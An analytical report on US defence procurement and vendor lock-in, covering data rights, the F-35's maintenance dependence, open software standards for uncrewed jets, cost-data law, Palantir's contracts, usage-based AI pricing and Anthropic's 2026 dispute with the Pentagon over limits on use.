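| Unlimited rights | Work developed entirely with government money | Use the data for any purpose and give them to anyone |
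| Government purpose rights | Work developed with both public and private money | Give the data to other firms for government work, but not for commercial use; the rights normally become unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights (data) and restricted rights (software) | Work developed with private money | Use the material internally, with few chances to share it with a rival firm |
| Specifically negotiated rights | Any work, if both sides agree | Whatever the agreement allows |
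| Commercial licence | Most commercial software | Whatever the seller's licence allows |

The funding test has two exceptions. The government has unlimited rights to form, fit and function data, which describe an item's size, connections and performance but not how it works inside. It also has unlimited rights to the data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data", and firms and officials disagree about what that term means. For example, a repair may require a mechanic to remove a panel, replace a seal and restore the coating. The instructions for removing the panel are maintenance data, but the recipe for curing the coating may be process data, and the mechanic cannot finish the repair without it.

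The government also cannot use its data rights unless it has the files. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) describes how hard it is for officials to check what contractors deliver. On the F/A-18 fighter, two staff members sample 5 per cent of each delivery and send the whole batch back if they find an error. They reject 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor has put improper restrictions on the documents.

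Poor records can make the Pentagon look more dependent on contractors than it is. A search of old contracts with an Air Force tool showed that the government already had full rights to a troublesome F-15 part. By February 2025, individual programmes could not use the tool because nobody would fund it. Each would have benefited a little, but none wanted to pay for all the others.

### Why buyers give up the rights early

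Suppose a firm offers the full drawings for a new aircraft for $100 million when the development contract is signed. With them, the military could hold competitions for repair work and save $20 million a year from year 11 to year 30. At a 4 per cent discount rate, those savings are worth about $184 million at signing, so the drawings are a good purchase.

But the programme office has to find the $100 million in the same years as it pays for test aircraft, and the savings will go to a different office long after the present managers have left. The programme office can keep the aircraft on schedule by not buying the drawings. If the military tries to buy them in year ten, the savings will by then be worth about $272 million, and the only firm that can sell the drawings can ask for almost that much.

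The Pentagon asked more than 200 programmes about data rights, and half of those that replied had gaps that hindered competition or repairs by the military. They attributed most of their sole-source justifications to missing data, software or licences. Nearly half said the price they had been quoted for the missing material was not fair and reasonable. The programmes were judging their own suppliers, so some complaints may be exaggerated.

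The Army tried for years without success to buy unlimited rights to the base version of the Stryker, an armoured vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the prime a sole-source support contract worth about $534 million over five years. When it added a new gun system to the Stryker, it gave higher marks to bidders who offered more data rights, and it got a complete set of drawings. The Army would have paid much of the $534 million to any supplier, so the figure does not measure the cost of lock-in. But the two cases suggest that when the Army seeks data rights matters more than how well it negotiates.

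GAO found that officials who are unsure what they will need may demand more data rights than they can use, which raises the price or leads firms not to bid. For many years the Pentagon also preferred to have contractors maintain its weapons, so it made sense to buy few technical drawings.

### What the Pentagon cannot do on the F-35

The F-35 is the best-known result of that policy. The original plan gave Lockheed Martin control of nearly everything from design to spare parts, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's plan to save the F-35's automated logistics system* (2019). *The F-35 and the Captured State*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, blames the company and "compliant Pentagon officials" for the lopsided contracts. The charge against the company needs little proof, since any firm would want such terms. The officials' reasons for agreeing matter more, because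 they had the power to refuse.

Military mechanics cannot repair serious corrosion on the F-35 without contractors because they lack the technical data, and there are too few contractors to do the work quickly. In 2023 the military's own depots could repair only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components, according to a GAO review reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Pentagon did not expect them to be able to repair all 68 until 2027. Many planned projects to let mechanics do more of the maintenance never started because of the price of the data or slow negotiations. The documents the government receives are often out of date, so the programme pays for access to the contractor's computer systems to see the current versions.

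In 2014 GAO advised the programme to write a strategy for its data needs. The programme published one in July 2025, about 24 years after development began.

The cost of this lock-in is difficult to estimate. In the 2025 fiscal year, American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44 per cent of the time. The programme office wants to raise that to 80 per cent by 2030, and estimates that this will cost about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend. Most of that money has little to do with data rights, since more than half is for spare parts and repair materials. The office blames its difficulties on years of buying aircraft before paying for the means to repair them. However, GAO warned in 2026 that the recovery plan does not resolve the data problem, which could hold back the other improvements. Officials also told GAO that the contractor "has a lot of leverage"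 when they negotiate performance targets.

The delays caused by lock-in are clearer with older equipment. Navy mechanics have tried for over a decade to buy the data for certain F/A-18 radio cables. They now take cables from grounded aircraft, because copying or stockpiling them would cost too much. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, a repair firm would not finish replacing a crane's motor unless the manufacturer was present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

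### The F-35's logistics software

Lockheed Martin also built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which handles the F-35's maintenance records, spare parts, mission planning and training. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that ALIS did not work properly and sometimes grounded aircraft that were fit to fly because its data was missing or inaccurate.

The Pentagon decided to replace ALIS, the F-35's logistics software, and then had to work out which parts of it the government owned. In 2019 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that officials were still going through the intellectual property with Lockheed Martin to make sure the government had access to "what it has paid for". A buyer cannot easily invite another company to take over a system if it does not know what it is allowed to show that company.

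The government was also responsible for much of the original failure. A GAO official told Federal News Network that the only real requirement in the early documents was to establish a logistics information system. The documents set no specific standards for accuracy, training or use on deployment. Lockheed Martin could therefore meet the requirement with a poor product, and an AI company could do the same under a contract that asks only for better decision-making.

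The replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), is faster and easier to deploy. But the military was still using ALIS in the 2025 fiscal year, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's testing office, expected the programme to move ALIS software onto ODIN and advised fixing ALIS's security faults first. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included the changeover, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). The Pentagon had set out to regain control from Lockheed Martin but ended up paying the company to carry out the transition. Lockheed Martin may well have been the cheapest choice, because switching to another supplier would be expensive.

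### The right to repair

Supporters of a military "right to repair" want the law to guarantee the armed forces the data, tools and software they need to fix their own equipment. In 2025 both chambers of Congress put versions of this into the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped them from the final text.

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee tried again, adopting an amendment by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, meant to give the Pentagon the technical data for repairs without relying on "contractor monopolies", according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In July the second-ranking officer of the Marine Corps wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing significant problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). Firms fear losing revenue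 and control of their designs, and the issue was still contentious in late October, according to Jovovic's *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (2026).

No general right to repair was law by early December 2026. The December 8 text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the F-35's technical data and incentive fees. The section before it authorises a single multi-year purchase of F-35s. An order that large would give the Pentagon a chance to get the data, as the Navy got the full drawings for the F/A-18 when it bought the last production lot. If the Pentagon signs the order first and asks for the data later, it will have given up its best bargaining position for years.

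More narrowly, GAO has proposed that Congress clarify what happens when process data are also needed for maintenance. That would settle cases like the coating recipe but do less for equipment sold under commercial licences, as much AI is.

### What ties a buyer to an AI system

Drawings matter less for AI, and several other things take their place. The $30 million switching cost in the Army example might consist of the following:

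| What the Army would have to replace | Work involved | Cost | What would reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Analysts label a million vehicles again | $1.5m | Owning the labels |
| Model weights | The rival trains a new model | $4m | Holding the weights, with the right to retrain them |
| Interfaces | Engineers rebuild links to 20 other systems | $10m | Published interfaces |
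| Operating logs | The Army runs both systems side by side for six months | $5m | Keeping its own usable copy |
| Security approval | Officials check the new software and supplier | $3.5m | Approving a second supplier early |
| Staff habits | 5,000 users retrain for two days each | $6m | Regular use of a second product |

Analysts label images to train a model to recognise what they contain. If two analysts spend 30 seconds each on every vehicle, labelling a million vehicles takes about 16,700 hours, or $1.5 million at $90 an hour. The delay may matter more than the money, because if only ten analysts were cleared to see the images, the job would take about a year, and the present supplier would have no competitor until they finished.

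A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a firm that has them can adapt the model without starting again. Weights fit poorly with the funding test for data rights, which assigns rights according to who paid for each smallest separable part. Suppose a company spends $50 million of its own on a general vision model, and the government pays $2 million to adapt it to classified images. The adaptation may change weights throughout the model, leaving no separate part for the government to claim. The contract therefore has to settle who may keep, run and retrain the adapted model, preferably before the government hands over the images.

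Interfaces cost the most in the example because each connected system adds to the cost. That helps explain why Palantir's platform, which collects information from many sources, stayed in place when the Pentagon replaced the Anthropic models inside it.

Operating logs record what the system reported, which reports users corrected and where it failed. Nobody can recreate them, because past patrols cannot be rerun. The present supplier can use the logs to improve its model, while a rival has to guess how hard the job is and will probably add a margin to its price for the risk. If the Army does not have the logs, it therefore faces both a higher switching cost and a higher price from the rival.

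The government itself imposes the cost of security approval. A new supplier may need cleared staff, secure premises and official permission to run its software on a classified network. There are good reasons for these requirements, but in an emergency they can rule out every firm that has not already met them.

Staff who switch to a new system must learn when to distrust it, which takes longer than learning its menus. The cost of retraining also grows with the number of users. More than 100,000 people use Palantir's Maven, and retraining that many for two days each at $75 an hour would cost $120 million. Palantir could gain this advantage over competitors without doing anything wrong, simply by having a product that many people use every day.

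The first four items in the example total $20.5 million, and a good contract could remove most of that. It would do little about the remaining $9.5 million, so the present supplier could still charge up to about $59.5 million against the rival's $50 million.

### Letting firms propose the product

A buyer can also cause a kind of lock-in by describing exactly what new technology it wants, because the firms that apply may be those that specialise in such requests and have few other customers.

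The Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms for applied research, offered a way to test this. Its traditional competitions had narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies both types with data on 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. Its main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19, when both types were on offer, and had never won such an award.

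Better firms win more often, so Howell and colleagues used the ranking that decided each competition to separate the effect of an award from the quality of the firm. Three evaluators scored every proposal, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff that it set separately from the scoring. If it had money for ten awards, the firms in tenth and eleventh place were probably almost equally good, but only one got the award. A later difference between firms just above and just below the cutoff is therefore good evidence of the award's effect.

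| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open topic | Specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no gain |
| Later venture capital funding | up 12 points | no gain |
| A later patent | up 8.9 points | no gain |
| Another award from the same programme | no effect | higher |

These effects are large, since only about 17 per cent of the firms in the sample won a later outside contract and about 7 per cent raised venture capital. Anduril's first government contract was an open award, in 2019. Howell and colleagues call the repeat awards under specified topics lock-in, but this differs from a high switching cost because the Air Force could easily have stopped funding these firms. Instead, it kept paying for research that neither it nor anyone else went on to buy.

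The gains from open topics also appeared among firms that had previously applied for specified topics, so the younger firms with fewer past defence contracts that open topics attracted probably don't fully explain them. Specified topics with looser wording also did better on patents than tightly worded ones. Howell and colleagues think that open topics let firms offer something the military did not know it could use, often a product they were already developing for civilian customers. A military contract then helps them persuade investors.

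The method measures the effect only on firms near the cutoff, although the results were similar across the wider sample. The awards went to small firms for unclassified research, so the study does not show how the Air Force should buy bombers. A later contract suggests that the military wanted a product, but does not show that the product worked in combat. Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research and Rathje worked for the Air Force, though the ranking method leaves them little room to favour either type of award.

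The study also covers the largest contractors, which received 30 to 40 per cent of the value of defence contracts between 1976 and 2019. As they merged, the quality of their innovation fell relative to the private sector, while their profits and assets grew. This trend does not establish that mergers or secure contracts caused the decline. Patents are also a poor measure of secret work, which makes up a larger share of the primes' work than of software companies' work.

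### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

On most aircraft, the maker decides which software can connect, so a new firm needs the maker's agreement to run its software, however good it is. For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force owns the rules for connecting software. These rules, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, set a common standard for mission software, which lets any firm write software for any aircraft that follows the standard.

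Suppose adapting a rival's software costs $40 million for an aircraft with proprietary interfaces and $5 million for one that follows the standard. The standard then lowers the maximum price the current software supplier can charge by $35 million, even if the Air Force never switches suppliers.

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that two software firms had begun semi-autonomous flight tests using the standard. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* described these pairings:

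| | General Atomics YFQ-42 | Anduril YFQ-44 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Collins software | flew | no flight announced |
| Shield AI software | no flight announced | flew |

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said the work proved that the Air Force was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The flights partly support this, because one standard worked on two airframes with software from two firms, but each firm's software flew on only one of them. Flying each firm's software on the other airframe would better test whether the Air Force can replace a vendor, particularly if it recorded how long each swap took, what it cost and how much help the aircraft's maker had to give. The flights were also only semi-autonomous, so they provide little evidence of how well the standard would work in combat, when the software has to react fastest.

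The Air Force reopened the aircraft competition to all five original contenders before awarding the production contracts that June, and General Atomics and Anduril won again (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). Helfrich said each aircraft would cost roughly a third as much as an F-35, which implies under $30 million, but would not say how many each firm would build. By the end of July, the first of Anduril's jets had come off its Ohio production line and General Atomics was starting to manufacture its own (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

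Having two aircraft in production gives the Air Force an alternative if one maker raises its price, but only if the other has spare capacity. It therefore helps that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build more aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*).

Anduril makes one of the aircraft and competes to supply the software for both, so it could learn about its own jet's behaviour earlier than Shield AI does, even if everyone follows the standard. The standard also does not cover repairs. Whether Air Force mechanics can fix the airframes without the manufacturers' help depends on the data rights in the production contracts, as it did with the F-35.

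### What open interfaces cost

Engineers object that a common standard can make a system perform worse. Suppose software designed for one aircraft can send it a new command every 20 milliseconds, while a standard that has to suit every aircraft allows one every 100 milliseconds. A jet flying at 250 metres a second would travel 5 metres between commands with its own software and 25 metres under the standard. The difference could matter a great deal when the jet is dodging a missile, but hardly at all when it is flying to a patrol area.

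The buyer can limit the loss by leaving the fast control loops to the aircraft's maker and standardising slower instructions, such as where to go and what to watch. The government also has to keep updating the standard, which requires engineers the Pentagon struggles to hire. Otherwise, when a new sensor produces data the standard cannot carry, its maker will add a proprietary connection, and after several such additions the system will be closed again.

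The more serious objection is that firms will invest less if they cannot keep what they develop to themselves. Suppose a company could spend $60 million of its own money on a new sensor and earn $100 million from it as the only supplier. If the government could give the design to rivals, the company would earn only $40 million and would not develop the sensor.

Howell and colleagues cite work by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, who found that government research contracts attract private investment partly because firms expect to receive later orders without competition. On this view, lock-in is part of the reward for innovation, like the production profits that Rogerson described as a prize. Removing it without replacing it would probably lead to fewer new products.

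A buyer can avoid lock-in without owning the contractor's design. If the buyer owns only the interface, the contractor still owns everything inside its sensor or software and can charge more for as long as its product is better. It loses only the extra it could have charged because switching suppliers was expensive. Some firms would still invest less because they were counting on that extra, but a firm with a better product has less to lose than one that relies mainly on customers being unable to leave.

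Where the military does need the design, it can negotiate an option to buy it at an agreed price while bidders are still competing, and pay only if it later uses the option. In another compromise, for the F/A-18, the Navy can share some of the drawings freely, but the manufacturer has the first right to make new parts and safety-critical ones. If the manufacturer declines, the Navy can give those drawings to another firm. A similar clause for AI could give the original company the first chance to retrain its model within, say, 30 days, and let the military give the weights and labels to a rival if the company refuses or runs late.

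Clauses that let the military replace a supplier's software work only if replacement is possible in practice, which the military can test before it needs to switch. If the Air Force put a different firm's software on a few of its uncrewed jets every year, it would learn how much switching costs, and therefore how much more than a rival its current supplier could charge.

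## Commercial pricing and the newer defence firms

A buyer that knows a rival's price can judge whether its supplier charges too much. Newer defence firms argue that the Pentagon would know such prices far more often if it bought weapons and software the way companies buy from each other. *The Reckoning*, an article in the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition, argues that these firms build quickly because they spend their own money on development. It adds that they sell working products instead of proposals, so the buyer can see what it is getting, and that they compete for fixed-price production contracts every few years, so prices fall.

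Each of these claims is true of some purchases. But commercial buying also takes away much of the Pentagon's power to see what a product costs to make, and several of the newer firms' largest deals have had no competition to make up for that loss.

### Development with private money

According to the article, newer firms spend 10 to 20 per cent of their revenue on research and development. Established primes spend 3 to 5 per cent and recover most of it through overhead charges on government contracts. A newer firm may lose money for years and can recover its losses only by winning production orders. Private funding therefore avoids the main objection to cost-plus contracts, because the firm gains nothing from extra hours.

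There is some evidence that the newer approach is faster. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop its uncrewed jets in 2024 and gave both companies production contracts in June 2026, whereas the costly programmes that GAO reviews take over 12 years on average. This comparison overstates the newer approach's advantage, since a small uncrewed jet is simpler than a destroyer and the Air Force paid for part of the development.

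The buyer also pays for private development, through the price. Suppose a firm spends $200 million developing a new drone, and only one such project in four reaches production, five years later. Investors who want 20 per cent a year need the successful project to earn about $2 billion, because it has to cover the three failures too. If the Pentagon paid for all four attempts on cost-plus terms, with an 8 per cent fee, it would spend $864 million, or about $1.05 billion by the fifth year if it borrows at 4 per cent. Private funding would cost the Pentagon less only if firms could do $200 million of cost-plus work for about $106 million.

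Some firms can do much better than that. In 2011, NASA used a cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by traditional methods would have cost almost $4 billion. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. But Falcon 9 is the best-known success of private development, and the average project probably saves much less.

### The 1962 law on cost data

A firm that keeps its costs low has no reason to pass the saving on unless a rival forces it to. In 1962, after revelations that defence companies were overcharging the government, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act to make up for the lack of competition in some purchases. The Act required suppliers in those purchases to hand over cost or pricing data and certify that the data were accurate, complete and current. The data can include labour costs, catalogue prices and invoices from comparable sales. If the data prove defective,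 the government can reduce the price afterwards.

Suppose a valve costs $600 to make and its only supplier asks $3,000. An officer with certified data can see the $600 cost and might settle on $700. Without the data, the officer will probably look up what the military paid last time, find that it was $2,800, and accept $3,000 as a normal increase. Overcharging can continue this way for decades.

The law applies only to contracts above a threshold, which Toh and Gledhill report rose from $100,000 in the original act to $2 million in 2025. They note that most Pentagon contracts are small purchases that fall below it.

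### TransDigm and Boeing

TransDigm's business depends on aircraft parts that few other firms make. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 of these parts and reported that the company had earned excess profits on 46 of them. TransDigm agreed to refund $16.1 million. A second review found $20.8 million in excess profits. The inspector general counted any profit above 15 per cent of cost as excess, and the company disputed this approach. The contracting officers had mostly followed the rules, which allowed them to rely on earlier prices.

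In 2024 the inspector general found that Boeing had overcharged the Air Force by nearly $1 million for spare parts, including soap dispensers at more than 80 times the commercial price. Officials had not checked the data they used to negotiate. Boeing objected that the cheaper dispensers did not meet the aircraft's specifications. That may be true, but when suppliers want the Pentagon to classify a military product as commercial, they tend to argue that it is similar to products sold commercially.

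These sums are small compared with the roughly $450 billion a year that the Pentagon spends on contracts. They come from samples, so the total overcharge is larger, but nobody knows by how much. Boeing disclosed that 93 per cent of its military contracts from 2022 to May 2023 were below the threshold. The figure is a share of the number of contracts, not their value, and firms sell many spare parts in small batches anyway, so it does not prove that Boeing split orders to avoid the rule.

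### Items "of a type" sold to the public

Contractors do not have to provide certified cost or pricing data for commercial products, whatever the price. The reasoning is that other customers would refuse to overpay, so the public price is fair. But Congress has extended the exemption to items "of a type" the public uses, and some of these have no public price. According to Toh and Gledhill, Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after it was classified as a commercial item. The Pentagon has also accepted as commercial the Army's licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anduril's underwater drones for the Navy.

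Suppose a company sells logistics software to 200 civilian customers for $1 million each. It spends $2 million adapting the software for classified networks and asks the Army for $15 million. The contracting officer can see the $1 million civilian price but has no comparable price for the other $14 million. Certified cost data would have shown that the adaptation cost $2 million.

Cost data are less useful for pricing software than for pricing physical parts such as valves. If a company spent $900 million developing its platform and an extra copy costs almost nothing, the cost of the Army's copy depends on how accountants divide the $900 million. It could be $2 million or $50 million, and the company would have good arguments for the higher figure. The prices other customers paid are better evidence, and a contracting officer can ask for them even when the product is exempt from certified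 cost data requirements.

The case for the exemption is stronger for small sellers. Suppose an accounting system that meets the Pentagon's rules costs $3 million a year. A firm that expects $5 million of military sales at a 20 per cent margin would earn $1 million before that cost and lose $2 million after it, so it would stay out of the market. For a firm with $500 million of military sales, the same system costs 0.6 per cent of those sales, but the exemption treats both firms the same.

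### What Congress changed for 2026

Congress debated several versions of these rules in 2025, and President Trump signed the final act on December 18. The act raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect*, 2026). It also raised the approval limit for sole-source awards from $10 million to $100 million, so senior officials need to review fewer of them (Taft, *FY26 NDAA*).

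The larger change concerns "nontraditional defence contractors", roughly firms that have not worked for the Pentagon under its full cost accounting standards in the past year. The standards do not cover commercial products, so a firm can sell the military hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of software and remain nontraditional. The act also raised the threshold for the full standards to $100 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026), so more firms will qualify as nontraditional.

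The Senate's bill would have made the Pentagon treat everything these firms sell as commercial. Section 1826 of the final act instead exempts them from submitting certified data, from the principles on which costs they may charge, and from several rules on their business systems. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* notes that the exemption is mandatory and has no dollar limit, although the detailed regulations had not yet been issued. PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules* cites an estimate that it could affect more than 90 per cent of the defence industrial base.

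An article in the National Law Review welcomed the change because officers will ask whether a price is reasonable rather than whether each cost is allowable, and because firms will face fewer lawsuits over accounting technicalities. This helps start-ups. But judging a price requires something to compare it with, and there may be nothing comparable when only one company sells a new kind of AI. A dollar limit would have kept the exemption for the firms that need it.

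Toh and Gledhill wanted Congress to lower the threshold to $750,000 instead. They also wanted it to restrict the commercial exemption to products sold in substantial quantities on the public market, as the Pentagon itself had proposed.

### The Pentagon asks for the data anyway

In August 2026 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told Pentagon officials to develop software that would collect cost data directly from contractors' financial systems. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*, reports that the policy covers every tier of the supply chain on contracts of $10 million or more, whether or not the law now requires certified data. Feinberg also wanted profit margins based on commercial practice for each type of product, and action on thousands of overdue cost reports.

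This could help with subcontractors, whose costs the Pentagon usually sees only through the prime. The Aerospace Industries Association replied that it could slow purchases and deter new suppliers. John Ferrari, a retired Army general, thought the system might only standardise how firms report costs, without giving the Pentagon free access to their accounts. The memo did not explain how the system would work or who would pay for it. A more basic weakness is that the legal remedy for defective data applies only to certified data, so the Pentagon will find it much harder to get its money back if a firm sends misleading figures that it never had to certify.

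The Pentagon was also trying to make its accounting rules easier for commercial firms. *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms* (Edwards, 2026) reports that two senior officials asked industry, in a letter of July 31, how to bring audit requirements closer to the accounting standards that companies already use. These aims are compatible, because a firm that could submit its ordinary accounts would have less reason to object to submitting them.

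### Other transaction agreements

Many AI purchases fall outside these rules because the Pentagon makes them through other transaction agreements. Congress first let the Pentagon's research agency use these agreements so that it could work with companies that would not sign a normal government contract. Congress later gave the same power to the rest of the department and let officials move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition. Awards then grew tenfold between 2016 and 2024.

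In a prototype agreement, the military and the firm can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the results, and the firm does not need a government accounting system. These terms make sense for an experiment, where the sums are small and the military may learn something even if the prototype fails, but they make less sense for production. Firms have reason to underbid for a prototype in order to win the production work, so the prototype's price is a poor guide to the price of production, which the winner will negotiate without a rival bid or certified cost data.

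Established primes have also received these agreements. Stockton, writing for the media outlet More Perfect Union, reported that Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin were among the four largest recipients in 2024. A prime can qualify if a nontraditional firm plays a significant part in the project or if the prime pays a third of the cost. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, told investors in April 2026 that the industry could move "more towards a commercial contracting system". Kathy Warden, who runs Northrop Grumman, saw no "desire by the department to push industry profitability down". Executives have reason to sound optimistic to investors, but they evidently do not expect commercial terms to reduce their profits.

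A reader of *The Reckoning* raised the related objection that if prototype agreements repay the research that firms claim to fund themselves, the government is still paying for development, but with less information about the cost.

### Palantir

Palantir is the best test of the newer firms' claims, because it is the largest of those that sell mainly software. According to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, it had revenue of $4.48 billion in 2025, 53.7 per cent of it from governments. The other 46 per cent came from customers who had alternatives and could refuse a bad price. Few established primes' defence units can show similar sales to such customers.

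The claim that newer firms compete has less support in Palantir's case. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The fixed-price contract had a ceiling of $480 million, and the Pentagon's announcement listed one bid. The Pentagon later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion without a new competition.

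In July 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement worth up to $10 billion and lasting up to ten years. The Army expected to save money by getting volume discounts and no longer paying resellers. One office buying for the whole Army plausibly gets a better price than dozens of offices buying separately. But the agreement also makes Palantir the easiest choice for each of those offices, because they can order its software under the existing agreement but have to arrange a new contract to buy a rival's.

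In August 2026 Feinberg signed a memo telling agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. The memo directed $244 million to the company, according to Jamison (2026) in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, traced the idea to a new Pentagon programme called BOND and reported that officials would not answer many questions about it. In September the Army gave Palantir another $48.1 million to modernise its ammunition management, according to Terrill (2026) in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*.

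It is hard to judge whether Maven is overpriced, because no other customer buys the same product and there is no market price to compare. If the Pentagon spent the full $1.3 billion evenly over five years and had 100,000 users throughout, it would pay about $2,600 per user each year, which is not obviously excessive for specialised software. The true figure could be higher because there were fewer users at first, or lower because the Pentagon may not spend up to the ceiling.

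Palantir's defenders can cite the doubling of Maven's users within nine months of 2026, during a war, as evidence that it works. This is better evidence than a demonstration, but it would be stronger if the users had been free to choose. Once senior officials tell agencies to find uses for a product, its use rises partly because agencies are following instructions. The Pentagon could learn more by letting a few commands choose between Maven and a competitor, with enough money in their budgets for either.

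### Investors who need growth

Private investors give newer firms money to build before they have a contract, and expect a large return. An investor who bought into Anduril at its reported target valuation of $60 billion and wanted to triple the money would need the company to be worth $180 billion. Investors valued Boeing at roughly twice its annual sales in early 2026. At that ratio, Anduril would need about $90 billion of sales a year, slightly more than Boeing had in 2025. If it could persuade investors to value it like a fast-growing software company, at ten times its sales, it would still need $18 billion a year.

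A company in this position has to grow quickly or disappoint its investors, so it has reason to announce contract ceilings as if they were orders, promise capabilities early, and push for large production orders before the military has finished testing. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that venture capital also changes what armed forces regard as normal by introducing the start-up habit of growing fast and fixing problems later. That habit is more dangerous in targeting software than in a delivery app, because people can be killed before a flaw is fixed.

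These pressures continue after a firm goes public. According to Dubach, Palantir was worth about $320 billion in late February 2026, or about 71 times its 2025 revenue. Its present contracts could not justify that price, however well it performed them.

The argument that pressure for growth leads investor-backed defence firms to overpromise is mostly about motives. There is little systematic evidence on whether they overpromise more than the established primes, which have often done so. Investors are also better than the Pentagon at ending funding for failing projects. The pressure for growth matters most where the buyer cannot check the firm's claims.

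Readers of *The Reckoning* doubted that the model could last. Export controls close much of the foreign market, so a firm may have too few customers to recover its research costs under fixed prices. One reader expected listed firms to raise their margins by buying cheaper parts, possibly from China, and asked what would happen if the established primes bought the newer firms. Such purchases would leave the Pentagon with fewer competing suppliers than the argument for commercial buying assumes.

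### Paying by use

AI companies often charge by use, for example per million words that a model reads and writes. The buyer pays nothing when the software is idle, which is an advantage over a large licence fee. But the seller earns more whenever the system does more work, whether or not that work is useful.

Suppose an intelligence unit asks a model 1,000 questions a day. A quick answer costs $0.50 and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a longer search costs $5 and is right 92 per cent of the time. Using the longer search for every question adds $4,500 a day and produces 20 more correct answers, at $225 each. That may be worth paying to learn whether a convoy is civilian, but not to answer a question about travel expenses. The unit should choose case by case, but the seller usually sets the default and has a financial incentive to make it the longer search.

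Charging by use can also give the seller a reason to make a detector more sensitive. If each alert triggers a paid follow-up search, a lower alert threshold brings in more revenue but leaves analysts with more false alarms to sort through. A flat fee creates the opposite incentive, because the seller saves money by giving shorter answers or quietly switching to a cheaper model. Most prices in the Pentagon's AI agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strong either incentive is. A buyer can limit both by controlling the settings itself and regularly checking a sample of answers at each price.

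### Anthropic's limits on use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two lawful uses of its product, although a company paid by use would normally welcome any. Its dispute with the Pentagon is the opposite of the usual complaint about contractors, because the seller wanted the buyer to do less with the product.

Judge Rita Lin set out the agreed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under a policy that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in place. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

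On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

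The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier's approval. Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in a December meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. Anthropic answered that its testing showed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when writing existing law. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

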